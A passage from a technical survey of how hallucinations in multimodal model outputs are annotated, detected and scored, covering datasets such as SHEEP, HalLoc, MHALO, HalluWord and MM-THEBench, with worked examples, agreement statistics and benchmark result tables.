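Five open models wrote 18,400 of the responses. Mickus and colleagues chose half of these at random and used a judge model, Gemma 3, to select the rest so that rarer types of error would appear more often. For the other 1,600, people wrote 100 responses in each of the four languages, each with a deliberate error. The researchers then machine-translated these into the other three languages and corrected the translations.

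To measure agreement on presence, meaning whether a response contains any hallucination, they used a version of a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha. It assumes that two annotators would agree half the time by chance:

agreement on presence = 1 − 2 × share of annotator pairs that disagree

A score of 0.46, for example, means that pairs disagree on 27% of responses. Mickus and colleagues measured agreement on type with the standard alpha, which estimates chance agreement from how often annotators use each label, and compared only the type of the first span when an annotator marked several in a response.

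| Agreement on | Random model responses | Preselected model responses | Human-written responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Type, all responses | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Type, where all annotators found a hallucination | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

Disagreements about type were often over whether an error was an invention or a mischaracterisation. The instructions are ambiguous here because they list imagined actions under invention and wrong activities under mischaracterisation. If a man is standing still and the model writes that he is waving, an annotator could reasonably choose either.

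The researchers measured agreement on spans with intersection over union, which averaged 0.42 on the preselected responses, or 0.31 when the types also had to match. Across all model responses, span overlap ranged from 0.35 in English to 0.43 in Italian and Chinese. Intersection over union is on a different scale from alpha, so these figures do not show that spans are harder to agree on than types.

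Annotators can agree that a claim is an error, and on the type of error, but disagree about where it starts and ends. In one French response, a model wrote that a black sheep was grazing, and all three annotators marked this as invention. One marked four short pieces of the response, another marked two longer stretches and the third marked the whole text. Their pairwise overlaps were 0.54, 0.58 and 0.66.

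Such differences affect how an evaluator should combine annotations. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023) describes an earlier dataset that counts a token as hallucinated only if at least two of three annotators marked it. According to *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions*, 80% to 86% of the hallucinated characters in SHEEP were marked by only one of the three annotators. A majority rule would discard them.

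SHEEP instead records the share of annotators who marked each character, and systems in the competition had to predict these shares. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a best average correlation of 0.58, or 0.46 when systems also had to predict the error type. Because the reference labels are this uncertain, a low score does not necessarily mean that a system missed an error.

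### Human-written and model-written errors

Annotators agreed most on the human-written responses, but the writers were told to include one type of error per response and make sure a reader could find it from the image. Errors in model-written responses are less clearly separated. The judge model Gemma 3 also did better on the human-written responses, choosing the same label as at least one annotator for 66% of them, compared with 46% to 57% of the model-written responses, depending on which model wrote them.

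Human-written errors can still help to rank judges, though an evaluator should expect lower accuracy on real model output. Mickus and colleagues had ten models label the responses and calculated an F1 score for each model in each language. Correlations between scores on human-written responses and scores on each of the five models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.92. The lowest was for Qwen3-VL. Scores on its responses correlated slightly better with scores on two other models' responses (0.77 each).

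### How fine the categories can be

A scheme with more types gives people more ways to disagree. Jin and colleagues asked three reviewers to check the spans and types on 100 responses labelled with the 12-type scheme. Pairs of reviewers gave the same verdict on 66% to 76% of the responses. Each reviewer approved 76% to 80% of the responses, so chance alone would produce agreement of 66% to 68%. Cohen's kappa is therefore very low, at 0.01 to 0.25. The formula used for presence in SHEEP, which sets chance at 50%, gives a higher 0.32 to 0.52. Jin and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to types, since the reviewers usually agreed on whether a span was hallucinated.

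Cai and colleagues report a much higher kappa of 0.79 for MHALO, with a majority of reviewers approving 95% of the labels. But the reviewers were three of the paper's authors, and they checked finished labels, which is easier than marking errors from scratch. The researchers had also created the errors in nearly half of the dataset by altering correct solutions, so they knew where those errors were.

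Dividing errors into fine categories also leaves some types with few examples. In SHEEP's English training data, mischaracterisation and invention make up 84.5% of the labelled spans, according to *SKstars at SHROOM* (2026). Only seven of the 3,375 marked spans in the HalluScope test set are misunderstood questions, so finding one more of them raises a detector's recall for that type by 14 percentage points.

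These figures support using a few broad categories for the main results, such as perception, reasoning and knowledge. Finer types still help show what to fix in a model. Before comparing models on a finer type, an evaluator should have several people label the same responses independently, and merge any types that the labellers cannot reliably tell apart.

### Which text to judge

An evaluator can judge the final answer, the raw reasoning chain, the model provider's summary of the chain, or steps that the prompt asks the model to write. The final answer is always available and is what most users rely on, but in the chart example, both misreadings appear in the raw chain and not in the final answer. A summary may leave out an error or its correction, or introduce a new error. Steps written on request are part of the answer, and the model may have done hidden reasoning before writing them.

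Evaluators cannot get the raw chain from many commercial models. In early 2026, Huang and colleagues read the chains of several open models and three commercial ones, Doubao-seed-1.6, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash did not show their chains, so the researchers prompted these models for steps instead. Some of the Claude chains may not be raw text either. When Anthropic released the first Claude 4 models in 2025, it announced that a smaller model would condense long chains before displaying them. Because providers can change what they show, an evaluator should check each model's current documentation and record the date and the kind of text received.

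Comparing models on different kinds of text can be misleading. Huang and colleagues measured the share of each model's steps that matched a required step. The share was 17% to 26% for the models whose chains they could read, and 33% to 40% for the four they had prompted for steps. The prompted models may reason more efficiently, but a raw chain also contains repetition and abandoned attempts that a model would leave out of an explanation for the user. A fairer comparison would prompt every model for steps and report the raw chains separately.

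### The written chain and the computation behind the answer

Even a raw chain may not fully show how the model reached its answer. The model computes the answer from the image and the question as well as the chain, so information can reach the answer without appearing in the chain. The answer may also be fixed before the model starts writing the chain.

The model that read the bars as 47 and 35 may have subtracted to get 12, or it may have judged the difference directly from the image and written the two readings to fit. The readings are false in both cases, so an evaluator can mark them as perception errors, but it can't tell from the text alone whether the model used them to get its answer.

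Huang and colleagues found that chains were correct much less often than final answers, and they suggest that the chains do not faithfully explain how the models decide. The gap is weak evidence for this, because a model can rely fully on a faulty chain and still answer correctly, as when two misreadings cancel out. It can also take a valid route that the reference steps do not include. Even a flawless chain may have had no influence on the answer.

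A better test is to change the chain and see whether the answer changes. An evaluator could replace 47 with 50, leave 35 as it is and let the model continue from there. If the model answers 15, it is using the written readings, but if it still answers 12, it is probably getting the difference from somewhere else. Ma and colleagues ran a similar experiment, described in the previous section, in which they changed the wording of chains, but its result may not hold for other models or for questions that require a calculation. Without such a test on the model being evaluated, an evaluator can report that a chain contains two misreadings, but not that they produced the answer.

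## Splitting an answer into claims and locating the false ones

Once an evaluator has chosen the error categories and the text to judge, software can find errors in two main ways. It can split the text into claims and check each one, or it can mark the wrong words directly.

### Checking one claim at a time

A claim checker splits the text into claims and sets aside anything that nobody could check, such as "let me look at the axis again". It then gathers evidence for each remaining claim and returns a verdict: supported, contradicted or unsupported. Take the earlier sales chart, with 42 for the north and 30 for the south. A model writes, "The north bar is at 47 and the south bar is at 35, so the north sold 12 more, because a new shop opened there." Checked against the chart, the claims get these verdicts:

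| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The north bar is at 47 | Contradicted |
| The south bar is at 35 | Contradicted |
| The north sold 12 more than the south | Supported |
| A new shop opened in the north | Unsupported |

The third claim passes, even though the model derived it from two false ones, because the checker compares it with the chart and not with the model's earlier readings.

FaithScore, first released in 2023, is an early version of this procedure for images. *HalLoc* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2025) describes it as a chain of large models that breaks a response into atomic facts and tests whether the image supports each one. *Unified Hallucination Detection for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) added specialised tools. According to *Fake Artificial Intelligence Generated Contents (FAIGC)*, a model such as GPT-4V extracts the claims, writes questions for the tools and uses their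 output to judge each claim. Cai and colleagues object that such tools work for objects and facts but not for claims that need complex reasoning, such as some claims about spatial relations.

*Multi-Faceted Evaluation and Mitigation of Emotion Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Zeng, Song and colleagues, 2026) studies models that take a clip with video and audio and explain what a person in it feels. The evaluator splits each explanation into claims and sorts them into six groups. Three concern perception (facial expression, action and sound) and three concern inference (first impression, logic and conclusion). A judge then checks each claim against the evidence for its group, such as the picture for a frown or the sound for a raised voice. For Qwen3-VL-8B, 5.7% of perception claims and 18.9% of inference claims failed the check.

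*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (Jang, Joshi and Yu, 2026) uses three verdicts instead of Zeng and colleagues' two (supported or not), but evaluates only text. Its judge, Gemma 4 31B, splits a medical explanation into single facts, replaces pronouns with what they refer to, keeps any negation and drops near-duplicates. The judge then compares each claim with the case, the answer options and a human-written explanation. If these don't settle a claim, a search program retrieves 20 passages from a library of 346,691, and the judge checks the claim again. Two of the researchers labelled 150 claims, and the judge agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other.

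The third verdict separates claims the sources contradict from those they neither confirm nor refute. When GPT-5.4-mini answered medical exam questions alone, 4.2% of its claims were contradicted and another 11.0% were unsupported. Most of its 15.3% hallucination rate therefore depends on what the sources cover, and a larger library could change it. When a panel of three DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash agents with a moderator replaced a single agent, contradicted claims fell from 5.6% to 4.9%, while unsupported ones rose from 14.7% to 17.4%. With only two verdicts, the results would have shown only the rise in the combined rate from 20.3% to 22.3%.

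Jang and colleagues also look for claims that conflict with each other. The judge checks whether both claims in each pair can be true, then re-examines apparent conflicts using the source and the full explanation. This can catch contradictions within a chain, but the number of pairs grows quickly, from 45 for 10 claims to 4,950 for 100. The judge also agreed less with the human annotators on this measure than on any other.

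### How splitting changes the error rate

Suppose a model describes a photograph with the sentence "A man in a red jacket is walking a black dog past a parked car." One program splits it into two claims:

- A man in a red jacket is walking a black dog.
- He is passing a parked car.

Another program splits it into seven: there is a man, he wears a jacket, the jacket is red, there is a dog, the dog is black, the man is walking the dog, and he is passing a parked car. The error rate depends on the split and on what is wrong:

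| What the photograph shows | Two claims | Seven claims |
|---|---|---|
| Everything matches, except that the dog is brown | 1 false of 2 (50%) | 1 false of 7 (14%) |
| Everything matches, except that there is no dog | 1 false of 2 (50%) | 3 false of 7 (43%) |

The coarse split gives the same result for a wrong colour and an invented animal. The fine split separates them, but it counts the invented dog three times, because the claims about its colour and the walk also depend on its existence. Park and colleagues avoid this in their labels by counting only the invented object as an error, not its attributes or relations. Counted this way, the second case also has one false claim out of seven.

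The proportion of each kind of claim also varies between models, which can reverse a ranking. In Zeng and colleagues' results, AffectGPT had a higher error rate than HumanOmni on both perception (48.7% against 39.8%) and inference (27.3% against 23.3%), but a slightly lower total error rate (32.4% against 32.8%). These rates imply that about a quarter of AffectGPT's claims concerned perception, compared with more than half of HumanOmni's, and both models did worse on perception than on inference. To compare two models, an evaluator should use the same splitter for both and report the number of claims of each kind.

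### Marking the wrong words

Because splitting rewrites the text, a verdict on a claim does not show which of the original words are wrong.

Park and colleagues built HalLoc to train detectors that mark individual tokens. It has 155,953 samples, most of which contain errors that GPT-4 inserted into correct text. For a picture with a glass window, the text might mention a glass shelf. Crowd workers checked a subset and found that 91% of the supposed errors were false. The researchers then trained HalLocalizer, a small model that uses the text and image to estimate the probability that each token is an object, attribute, relationship or scene error.

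They compared it with a simpler signal, the log-probability that LLaVA assigned to each token. The last column below shows roughly what a detector would score by marking every word as false:

| Type of text | Average words | Words that are false | HalLocalizer F1 | Log-probability F1 | Marking every word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 1.05 | 91% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Sentences | 7.21 | 28% | 0.91 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
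| Captions | 57.53 | 5% | 0.71 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

The 0.95 score for short answers is almost uninformative, because nearly every word in them is false. HalLocalizer clearly helps on sentences and captions, whereas log-probability is barely better than marking everything as false.

MHALO, the benchmark by Cai and colleagues, tests detectors on 2,155 responses that average 72 tokens. Its main score matches the detector's spans with the annotators' and accepts a pair if their intersection over union is at least 0.5:

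F1-IoU = 2 × matched pairs ÷ (spans the detector marked + spans the annotators marked)

In one example, a model lists objects from right to left as "a cup, a spoon, and a plate", with the cup and plate swapped. The annotators marked "cup" and "plate", and a detector marked only "a plate". One of the two words in that span matches "plate", so the pair just meets the 0.5 threshold. F1-IoU is therefore 2 × 1 ÷ (1 + 2) = 0.67. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* instead gives partial credit for the share of each span that the other side covers. Precision, recall and F1 are then all 0.5.

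The best general model in the original test, GPT-4o, reached an F1-IoU of 40.6%. HaloDet-4B, which Cai and colleagues trained for the task, reached 53.8%. All the detectors had trouble recognising responses without errors. HaloDet-4B's F1 for recognising them was only 39.0%, and the best general model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 29.7%.

### Detecting, classifying and explaining

HalluScope, by Jin and colleagues, marks each false span, assigns it one of MHALO's 12 types, and explains what is wrong and how to fix it. Its training data came from a base model's answers. Gemini 3 Pro inserted errors into the correct answers and labelled the existing errors in the incorrect ones. About 47% of the training samples contain inserted errors.

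The detector first learned to imitate these labels, and reinforcement learning then rewarded it for finding the right spans and types. Part of the reward depends on the number of spans. If the reference has m spans and the detector marks n, the reward for location is multiplied by

exp(−(n − m)² ÷ m)

If there are three true spans, marking three leaves the detector's reward unchanged, but marking five multiplies it by 0.26. This discourages the detector from marking everything suspicious.

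On MHALO, HalluScope-8B reached an average F1-IoU of 57.6%, compared with 48.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, the best general model in that comparison. Jin and colleagues changed the metric and left out 155 responses, so these figures are not directly comparable with those of Cai and colleagues. On Jin and colleagues' own test of 733 responses, HalluScope-8B scored 67.7% for location and 59.6% for type, compared with 61.2% and 53.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. HalluScope had an advantage on this test because the test labels came from the same process as the training labels.

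HalLoc's captions are a more independent test. HalluScope-8B found 89.1% of the errors in them and gave 71.0% the right type as well. GPT-5.5 found 75.7% and classified 60.9% correctly. These figures do not show how many correct words either model also marked as errors.

To test whether explanations help, the researchers had Qwen3-VL-8B revise its answers over four rounds with different feedback:

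| Feedback | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (first answer) | 68.8% |
| A warning that the answer may be wrong | 76.8% |
| The false spans | 77.6% |
| The false spans and their types | 79.4% |
| Spans, types and explanations | 81.2% |

Almost two-thirds of the improvement came with the bare warning, which gives no detail about the error. But on AMBER's image descriptions, the warning raised the share of this model's responses that contained a hallucination from 54.2% to 64.4%, while full feedback lowered it slightly, to 52.9%. Full feedback helped the older LLaVA-1.5-7B much more, lowering its share from 33.3% to 20.5%.

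### A public competition: SHROOM-Visions

SHROOM-Visions 2026, the competition on the SHEEP dataset, drew 27 teams and 623 submissions, according to Vázquez and colleagues. The TÜRKSAT team led in English, and vroom-vroom, the team behind *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions*, led in the other three languages:

| Language | Leading team | Correlation with annotators | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
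| English | TÜRKSAT | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| French | vroom-vroom | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Italian | vroom-vroom | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Chinese | vroom-vroom | 0.61 | 0.53 |

TÜRKSAT combined the verdicts of several judge models into a probability for each character, then trained smaller classifiers to reproduce those probabilities. Vroom-vroom trained multimodal models to repeat the response with tags around the false parts that give a type and a confidence level. According to *SpanCalib-VLM*, which describes another entry, classifiers that label tokens are fast and give more reliable probabilities than models that write out the false spans, but they miss more spans. That entry used a model that writes out spans to find candidates and a classifier to set their probabilities.

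The rankings are uncertain. Vázquez and colleagues resampled the test responses 25,000 times, and on the score that includes error types, TÜRKSAT's 95% interval in English ran from first to tenth place. Responses without errors also distort the scores. If no annotator marked anything, the correlation is undefined, so a system gets full credit for marking nothing. Between 15.5% and 25.5% of the test responses had no marked errors, depending on the language, but systems left 30.7% to 46.0% of responses unmarked. An average therefore mixes the ability to locate errors with the tendency to mark nothing, and an evaluator should report responses with and without errors separately.

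### HalluWord: six models and 9,000 test responses

The errors in HalLoc were inserted, and MHALO and HalluScope also rely on inserted errors for much of their data. For *HalluWord*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) instead collected unedited model responses. They gave 15,341 image-question pairs to six open models: LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, InternVL2-4B, InternVL3.5-4B, GLM-4.6V-Flash and Qwen3.5-4B. The test set contains all six responses to 1,500 of these pairs, half of which have AI-generated images. Of these 9,000 responses, 57% contain an error, but only 8.5% of the words are false.

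GPT-6.1-sol and Claude 5.0 Opus each labelled the smallest set of false words in every response, given the image, the question and the reference answer. They chose identical words for 83.3% of responses, and the researchers kept those labels. For another 8.2%, the choices overlapped, so the researchers kept the shared words and people reviewed the other words. People also reviewed the remaining 8.4% of responses. A separate human audit of 300 responses found five questions unsuitable for this kind of labelling.

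The detectors in the comparison need different kinds of access:

- An uncertainty score uses the probabilities that the answering model assigned to its own tokens. It needs those probabilities but no training, only a threshold above which a word counts as false.
- A probe is a small classifier that uses the answering model's internal states, the numbers it computes while processing each token. It needs access to those states, which usually means having the model's weights, and it normally needs labelled errors from that same model.
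- An external detector is a separate model that receives the image, the question and the finished response. It needs nothing from inside the answering model, so it also works on commercial models that outsiders can use only through an interface.

A probe needs little extra compute because it uses states the answering model has already produced. But if that model misread a bar in a chart with full confidence, its states may contain little sign of the mistake, while an external detector can examine the chart again.

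Here are the main F1 scores on individual words. The first column of scores shows the average over five of the answering models. The second is for Qwen3.5-4B, whose labels Shi and colleagues withheld from training.

| Detector | Kind | F1, five models | F1, Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token log-probability | Uncertainty score | 25.8% | 22.8% |
| Best probe, trained for each model | Probe | 57.8% | – |
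| OmniProbe | Probe trained only on LLaVA | – | 47.8% |
| HalluScope-8B | External, trained on other data | 41.7% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | External, prompted | 57.6% | 52.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | External, prompted | 69.4% | 63.9% |
| GPT-6.1-sol | External, prompted | 70.5% | 65.8% |
| OmniDetect-27B | External, trained on HalluWord | 70.1% | 64.5% |

Marking every word as false would give an average F1 of about 17% on the five models, so the uncertainty score adds little. Its threshold came from LLaVA's responses, which may have lowered its F1 on the other models. But its AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, was also low, at 0.70 against 0.92 for the best probes.

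The probes' F1 is much lower than their AUC because correct words greatly outnumber false ones, so wrongly flagging even a small share of the correct words lowers precision.

### Reusing a detector on a new model

OmniProbe and OmniDetect are Shi and colleagues' attempts to avoid labelling errors for every new model. A probe trained on one model does not work directly on another, because the internal states can differ in size and meaning. OmniProbe translates between them in three steps:

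1. Train a probe on LLaVA's labelled responses and freeze it.
2. Run the new model's responses through LLaVA, so that each word has a state from both models.
3. Fit a linear map that turns the new model's states into LLaVA's, then apply the frozen probe to the result.

OmniProbe doesn't need labelled errors from the new model. On the four other models in the five-model group, it averaged 49.5%, compared with 55.1% for the same type of probe trained on each model's own labels. The gap ranged from about 2 points for Qwen2.5-VL-3B to 12 for GLM-4.6V-Flash.

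OmniDetect starts from Qwen3.8-27B and adds a classifier that gives each word a probability of being false. It learns first from the word labels. Then a frozen copy of the detector also receives the reference answer, and the detector learns to match that copy's probabilities without the answer. Most of the improvement came from the first stage, which raised F1 from 57.6% for the untrained model to 68.1%. The second stage raised it to 70.1%. With the reference answer also available during the test, F1 rose only to 74.2%, so providing the right answer doesn't remove most of the errors in locating false words.

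A much smaller open detector can thus match GPT-6.1-sol on this task if a team has the labels to train it. OmniDetect also did better on some subjects than others, scoring about 80% on questions about counting and reading text but about 60% on questions about size and shape.

### From ten-word answers to reasoning chains

HalluWord's test responses average 9.7 words, so scores on it may not hold for long reasoning chains. Suppose a detector has 70% precision and 70% recall on this test, where 8.5% of the words are false. It wrongly marks about 2.8% of the correct words. At the same rates, in a chain of 1,000 words with ten false ones, it would catch seven of the false words and wrongly mark about 28 correct ones. Precision would be 20% and F1 about 31%. The rates could also change, because a detector may have to compare a word with something written hundreds of words earlier. Shi and colleagues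 removed 177 responses with long passages of hallucination that they could not trace to individual words, and reasoning chains may contain more such passages.

Another problem with GPT-6.1-sol's score is that the model helped produce the labels. If it and Claude both missed an error when labelling, the word counts as correct, and GPT-6.1-sol loses no points for missing it again as a detector. The advantage is probably not large, since Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled nothing and scored only 1.1 points less. GPT-6.1-sol also saw the reference answer when labelling but not when detecting. OmniDetect benefits similarly because it trained on labels from the same process. The half-point gap between the two is therefore weak evidence of which would agree better with people.

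Results on inserted errors may not carry over to errors that models make themselves. On MHALO, HalluScope-8B had an F1-IoU of 67.1% and 74.3% on the two sets of maths solutions with inserted errors, but only 43.7% and 45.3% on the two sets drawn from annotated model responses. The difference in subject may explain part of this gap, since Gemini 3 Flash, which lacks HalluScope's training, also did better on the maths sets. HalluScope's 41.7% on HalluWord suggests the same weakness, but the format may have lowered that score, because HalluWord expects single words and HalluScope learned to mark spans.

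People can label the errors that models make naturally in longer text, but this takes many annotators. For *ZINA* (2026), a method that locates and corrects errors, 211 people marked 6,900 image descriptions from twelve models. But image descriptions lack the calculations, abandoned attempts and corrections found in reasoning chains. Before relying on any of these detectors for reasoning chains, an evaluator should have people mark the errors in a sample of chains from the model being evaluated, then test the detector on that sample.

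## Scoring a reasoning chain against a reference chain

A detector that finds every false statement in a reasoning chain still gives an incomplete picture, because the steps depend on each other. In the chart example, a claim checker accepts the difference of 12, although the model calculated it from two misread bars, and marks the total of 82 as false, although the addition is right. Long chains also repeat statements, so one misreading can be counted as five errors. They contain true statements that do not help to answer the question. A checker that examines only what the model wrote also cannot detect a step the model skipped.

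A reference chain deals with some of these problems. It is a checked list of the steps needed to answer a question, and a judge compares the model's chain with it.

### How MM-THEBench builds its references

MM-THEBench, a January 2026 benchmark by Huang and colleagues, has 1,340 questions from eight existing datasets. Their subjects include maths problems, scientific charts, spatial puzzles and computer screens. Most questions come with a single image, but 39 have several images and 119 have a video.

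Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a reference chain for each question. Annotators checked that every step was correct and necessary, and added any missing steps. This took about 120 hours, or a little over five minutes per question. The finished chains have 4.17 steps on average and 12 at most. About 60% of the steps involve reasoning, 50% perception and 15% knowledge, and a step can involve more than one of these.

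Gemini then turned each chain into a rubric, a list of specific criteria that a judge marks one by one. One item reads, "Does the model correctly identify the fit line as a horizontal line?" Each item has a category and a point value based on its difficulty. On average, a rubric has 6.25 of these items, worth 29.4 points in total. Every question also gets the same three general items: whether the chain uses the image accurately (6 points), whether it is coherent (8) and whether it is sufficient to support the answer (9).

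### Scoring the answer, the steps and the rubric

The judge is Qwen3-32B, an open text-only model. It can't process the image, so it relies on the reference chain for a description of it. The judge works in three stages.

1. It extracts the final answer and compares it with the correct one. An open-ended answer can earn half credit:

   accuracy = (right answers + 0.5 × partly right answers) ÷ all answers

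2. It splits the model's chain into steps. For each reference step, it then looks for the one step in the chain that comes closest in meaning:

   step precision = steps in the chain that match a reference step ÷ all steps in the chain

   step recall = reference steps found in the chain ÷ all reference steps

3. It marks each rubric item as satisfied or not. If an item fails, the judge also records whether a hallucination was the reason. The hallucination-free score, or H-score, is one minus the hallucinated share of the points:

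   H-score = 1 − (points on items that failed through hallucination ÷ all points)

Suppose the reference chain for the chart question has three steps: the north bar is at 42, the south bar is at 30, and the difference is 12. The rubric gives 4 points for each reading and 5 for the subtraction, plus the 23 points of the general items, which makes 36. Three models answer:

- The first writes that the chart shows sales by region, reads the bars as 47 and 35, subtracts to get 12, and checks the result by adding 12 to 35. That makes five steps, of which only the difference matches the reference. It fails both reading items and the general item on using the image, 14 points in all.
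- The second also starts with what the chart shows, reads both bars correctly and then gets 13. Two of its four steps match. It fails the subtraction item and the general items on coherence and support, 22 points in all.
- The third gets everything right but takes 15 steps, because it also describes the axes and the other bars and repeats the subtraction.

| Chain | Answer | Step precision | Step recall | H-score |
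|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreads both bars, answers 12 | Right | 1/5 = 20% | 1/3 = 33% | 61% |
| Subtracts wrongly, answers 13 | Wrong | 2/4 = 50% | 2/3 = 67% | 39% |
| Correct but long, answers 12 | Right | 3/15 = 20% | 3/3 = 100% | 100% |

The first and third chains have the same step precision, although one contains two false readings and the other contains none. The H-scores depend heavily on the three general items. Without them, the first chain would score 38% and the second 62%, reversing their order. In MM-THEBench, these items supply about 44% of the points on an average question.

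### Results for 14 models

Huang and colleagues tested 14 2025-generation models. The table shows the results on the image questions, in per cent. The last four models' chains are hidden, so the judge scored the steps that the prompt asked them to write. Their rows are therefore not directly comparable with the first ten.

| Model | Text judged | Accuracy | Step precision | Step recall | H-score |
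|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-4.5V | Chain | 50.8 | 17.8 | 42.5 | 90.0 |
| GLM-4.1V-Thinking | Chain | 53.9 | 20.4 | 40.8 | 92.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Chain | 54.2 | 17.4 | 46.3 | 91.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | Chain | 60.0 | 20.1 | 51.6 | 91.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Chain | 61.1 | 25.6 | 53.6 | 93.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Chain | 61.2 | 21.9 | 56.2 | 92.4 |
| InternVL3.5-241B | Chain | 62.5 | 21.4 | 54.2 | 94.0 |
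| GLM-4.5V | Chain | 63.1 | 23.2 | 47.1 | 92.8 |
| Doubao-seed-1.6 | Chain | 63.1 | 24.3 | 51.7 | 92.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking | Chain | 70.6 | 23.4 | 58.3 | 94.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Requested steps | 65.4 | 33.2 | 62.8 | 94.8 |
| o3 | Requested steps | 65.6 | 37.5 | 59.6 | 95.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Requested steps | 67.3 | 39.9 | 70.2 | 95.7 |
| GPT-5 | Requested steps | 67.9 | 39.6 | 59.2 | 94.0 |

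Qwen3-VL-235B's lead in accuracy comes from 99 questions in one dataset, which ask for the coordinates of an element on a computer screen. Qwen3-VL-235B got 66% of these right and GPT-5 got 1%. Some models answered in the wrong format, and others placed the box far from its target. Without these questions, GPT-5 would lead with about 74%, against 71% or 72% for Qwen3-VL-235B.

Neither step precision nor the H-score measures the share of steps that are false, so precision near 20% is compatible with an H-score above 90%. Precision counts every unmatched step as a failure, even if it is true. Each reference step is paired only with its best match, so a chain of 20 steps cannot have precision much above 21% on an average question. Qwen3-VL-235B's recall corresponds to about 2.4 matched steps per question, and its precision implies a chain of roughly ten steps. The other seven or eight could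 be false, repeated or unnecessary.

The H-score, on the other hand, counts a hallucination only if it makes a rubric item fail. Omitted steps don't lower the score, so by these rules an empty chain would score 100%. The judge also misses some errors because it can't see the image. If a model describes green bars as blue and the reference chain doesn't mention colour, the judge can't detect the error.

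### Hallucinated chains, wrong answers and length

Fewer than 15% of right answers had a hallucination in the chain, compared with more than 30% of wrong answers. For a model near 30%, most wrong answers had no recorded hallucination, although the model must have made a mistake or skipped something.

The rate of wrong answers also varied with the type of hallucination. Across eight models, chains with perception hallucinations ended in a wrong answer 49% to 65% of the time, compared with 65% to 85% for chains with reasoning hallucinations. The difference was statistically significant for five of the eight models. Huang and colleagues infer that reasoning hallucinations are more harmful, but part of the link between these hallucinations and wrong answers may come from the scoring. The judge has the correct answer when it marks the rubric, and one general reasoning item covers whether the chain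 supports the final answer. A wrong answer therefore gives the judge a reason to fail that item.

Chain length was only weakly related to hallucination. The researchers divided the number of tokens in each chain by the number in its reference, which partly adjusts for harder questions needing more steps. Across five models, the correlation between this ratio and the rate of reasoning hallucinations ranged from 0.05 to 0.23. Even at 0.23, the ratio accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that rate. For perception hallucinations, the correlations ranged from 0.05 to 0.12.

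This doesn't contradict the strong effect of length on response-level labels, because a rubric has the same number of items however long the chain is. A model that misreads the north bar fails the same item whether it states the misreading once or ten times.

### Valid routes that the reference leaves out

A model can also compare the two bars without reading either value. It might find that the north bar ends six gridlines above the south bar, that the gridlines are 2 apart, and that the difference is therefore 12. This reasoning is correct, but only the last step matches the reference, so recall is 33%, the same as for the model that misread both bars. The response would also fail the two rubric items on reading the bars.

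*Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* (2026) tests how much the choice of reference matters. Its benchmark, StepSTEM, has 283 graduate-level science, engineering and maths problems. Experts wrote a second reference solution for 72 of them and a third for 14. The same chain often received substantially different scores under different references, so the benchmark keeps the highest score. To find the angular momentum of two rotating masses in one problem, GPT-5.4 calculated it for each mass separately, while Gemini 3.1 Pro used the inertia tensor, a table of numbers that describes how mass is distributed around the axes. Both were right, and each matched a different reference.

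Keeping the best score helps only if one of the references follows the model's route, and three-quarters of the StepSTEM problems have a single reference. On average, 3.3 of a reference's 7.2 steps are images, and models that produce only text get zero for these. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 38.3% of the text-answer problems correctly and had an overall process score of 37.9. GPT-5.4 with an image generator answered 33.2% correctly but had a process score of 71.5. The two systems covered the text content of the references almost equally well (75.0 and 74.5), so most of the gap in process scores comes from the missing images. That penalty is misleading for an evaluator who wants to know whether the reasoning is sound.

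### MME-CoT: accepting correct steps outside the reference

An earlier benchmark, *MME-CoT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), dealt with part of this problem. It has 1,130 questions and 3,865 annotated key steps for the 837 that require reasoning. GPT-4o drafted the solutions from each question and its correct answer, and people extracted the key steps. If a question had several solutions, the annotators had to supply all of them. The benchmark computes recall against the solution that best matches the model's chain.

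Precision is calculated differently than in MM-THEBench. The judge here, GPT-4o, accepts a step if it appears in the reference, is logically correct, or agrees with the annotated description of the image. The calculation excludes statements of background information. The gridline solution and the correct 15-step chain would therefore both have perfect precision.

MME-CoT measures redundancy with a separate relevance score. The judge finds the share r of steps that work towards the answer, and the benchmark stretches the top of the scale to make differences easier to see:

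relevance score = (r − 0.8) ÷ (1 − 0.8)

QVQ-72B, an early open reasoning model, scored 83.7%, which means that about 97% of its steps were relevant. A reader who mistook the rescaled score for the percentage of relevant steps would think the chains contained about five times as much irrelevant material as they did.

The benchmark also scores reflection, where a model goes back over its earlier work. A reflection is valid if it corrects a mistake or confirms a conclusion with a new insight. 62% of QVQ's reflections met this standard. Jiang and colleagues examined 200 of its responses and found four kinds of failure. Most often, the model replaced one wrong conclusion with another. In other cases it proposed a new approach without carrying it out, repeated what it had already written, or turned a correct conclusion into a wrong one. The benchmark gives a score of 100% to models that do not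 reflect, so this score can't be used to compare them with models that do.

MM-THBench added finer error categories and a judge that anyone can run, but its step precision combines whether a step is correct with whether the question needs it. MME-CoT reports these separately.

### One model, opposite results

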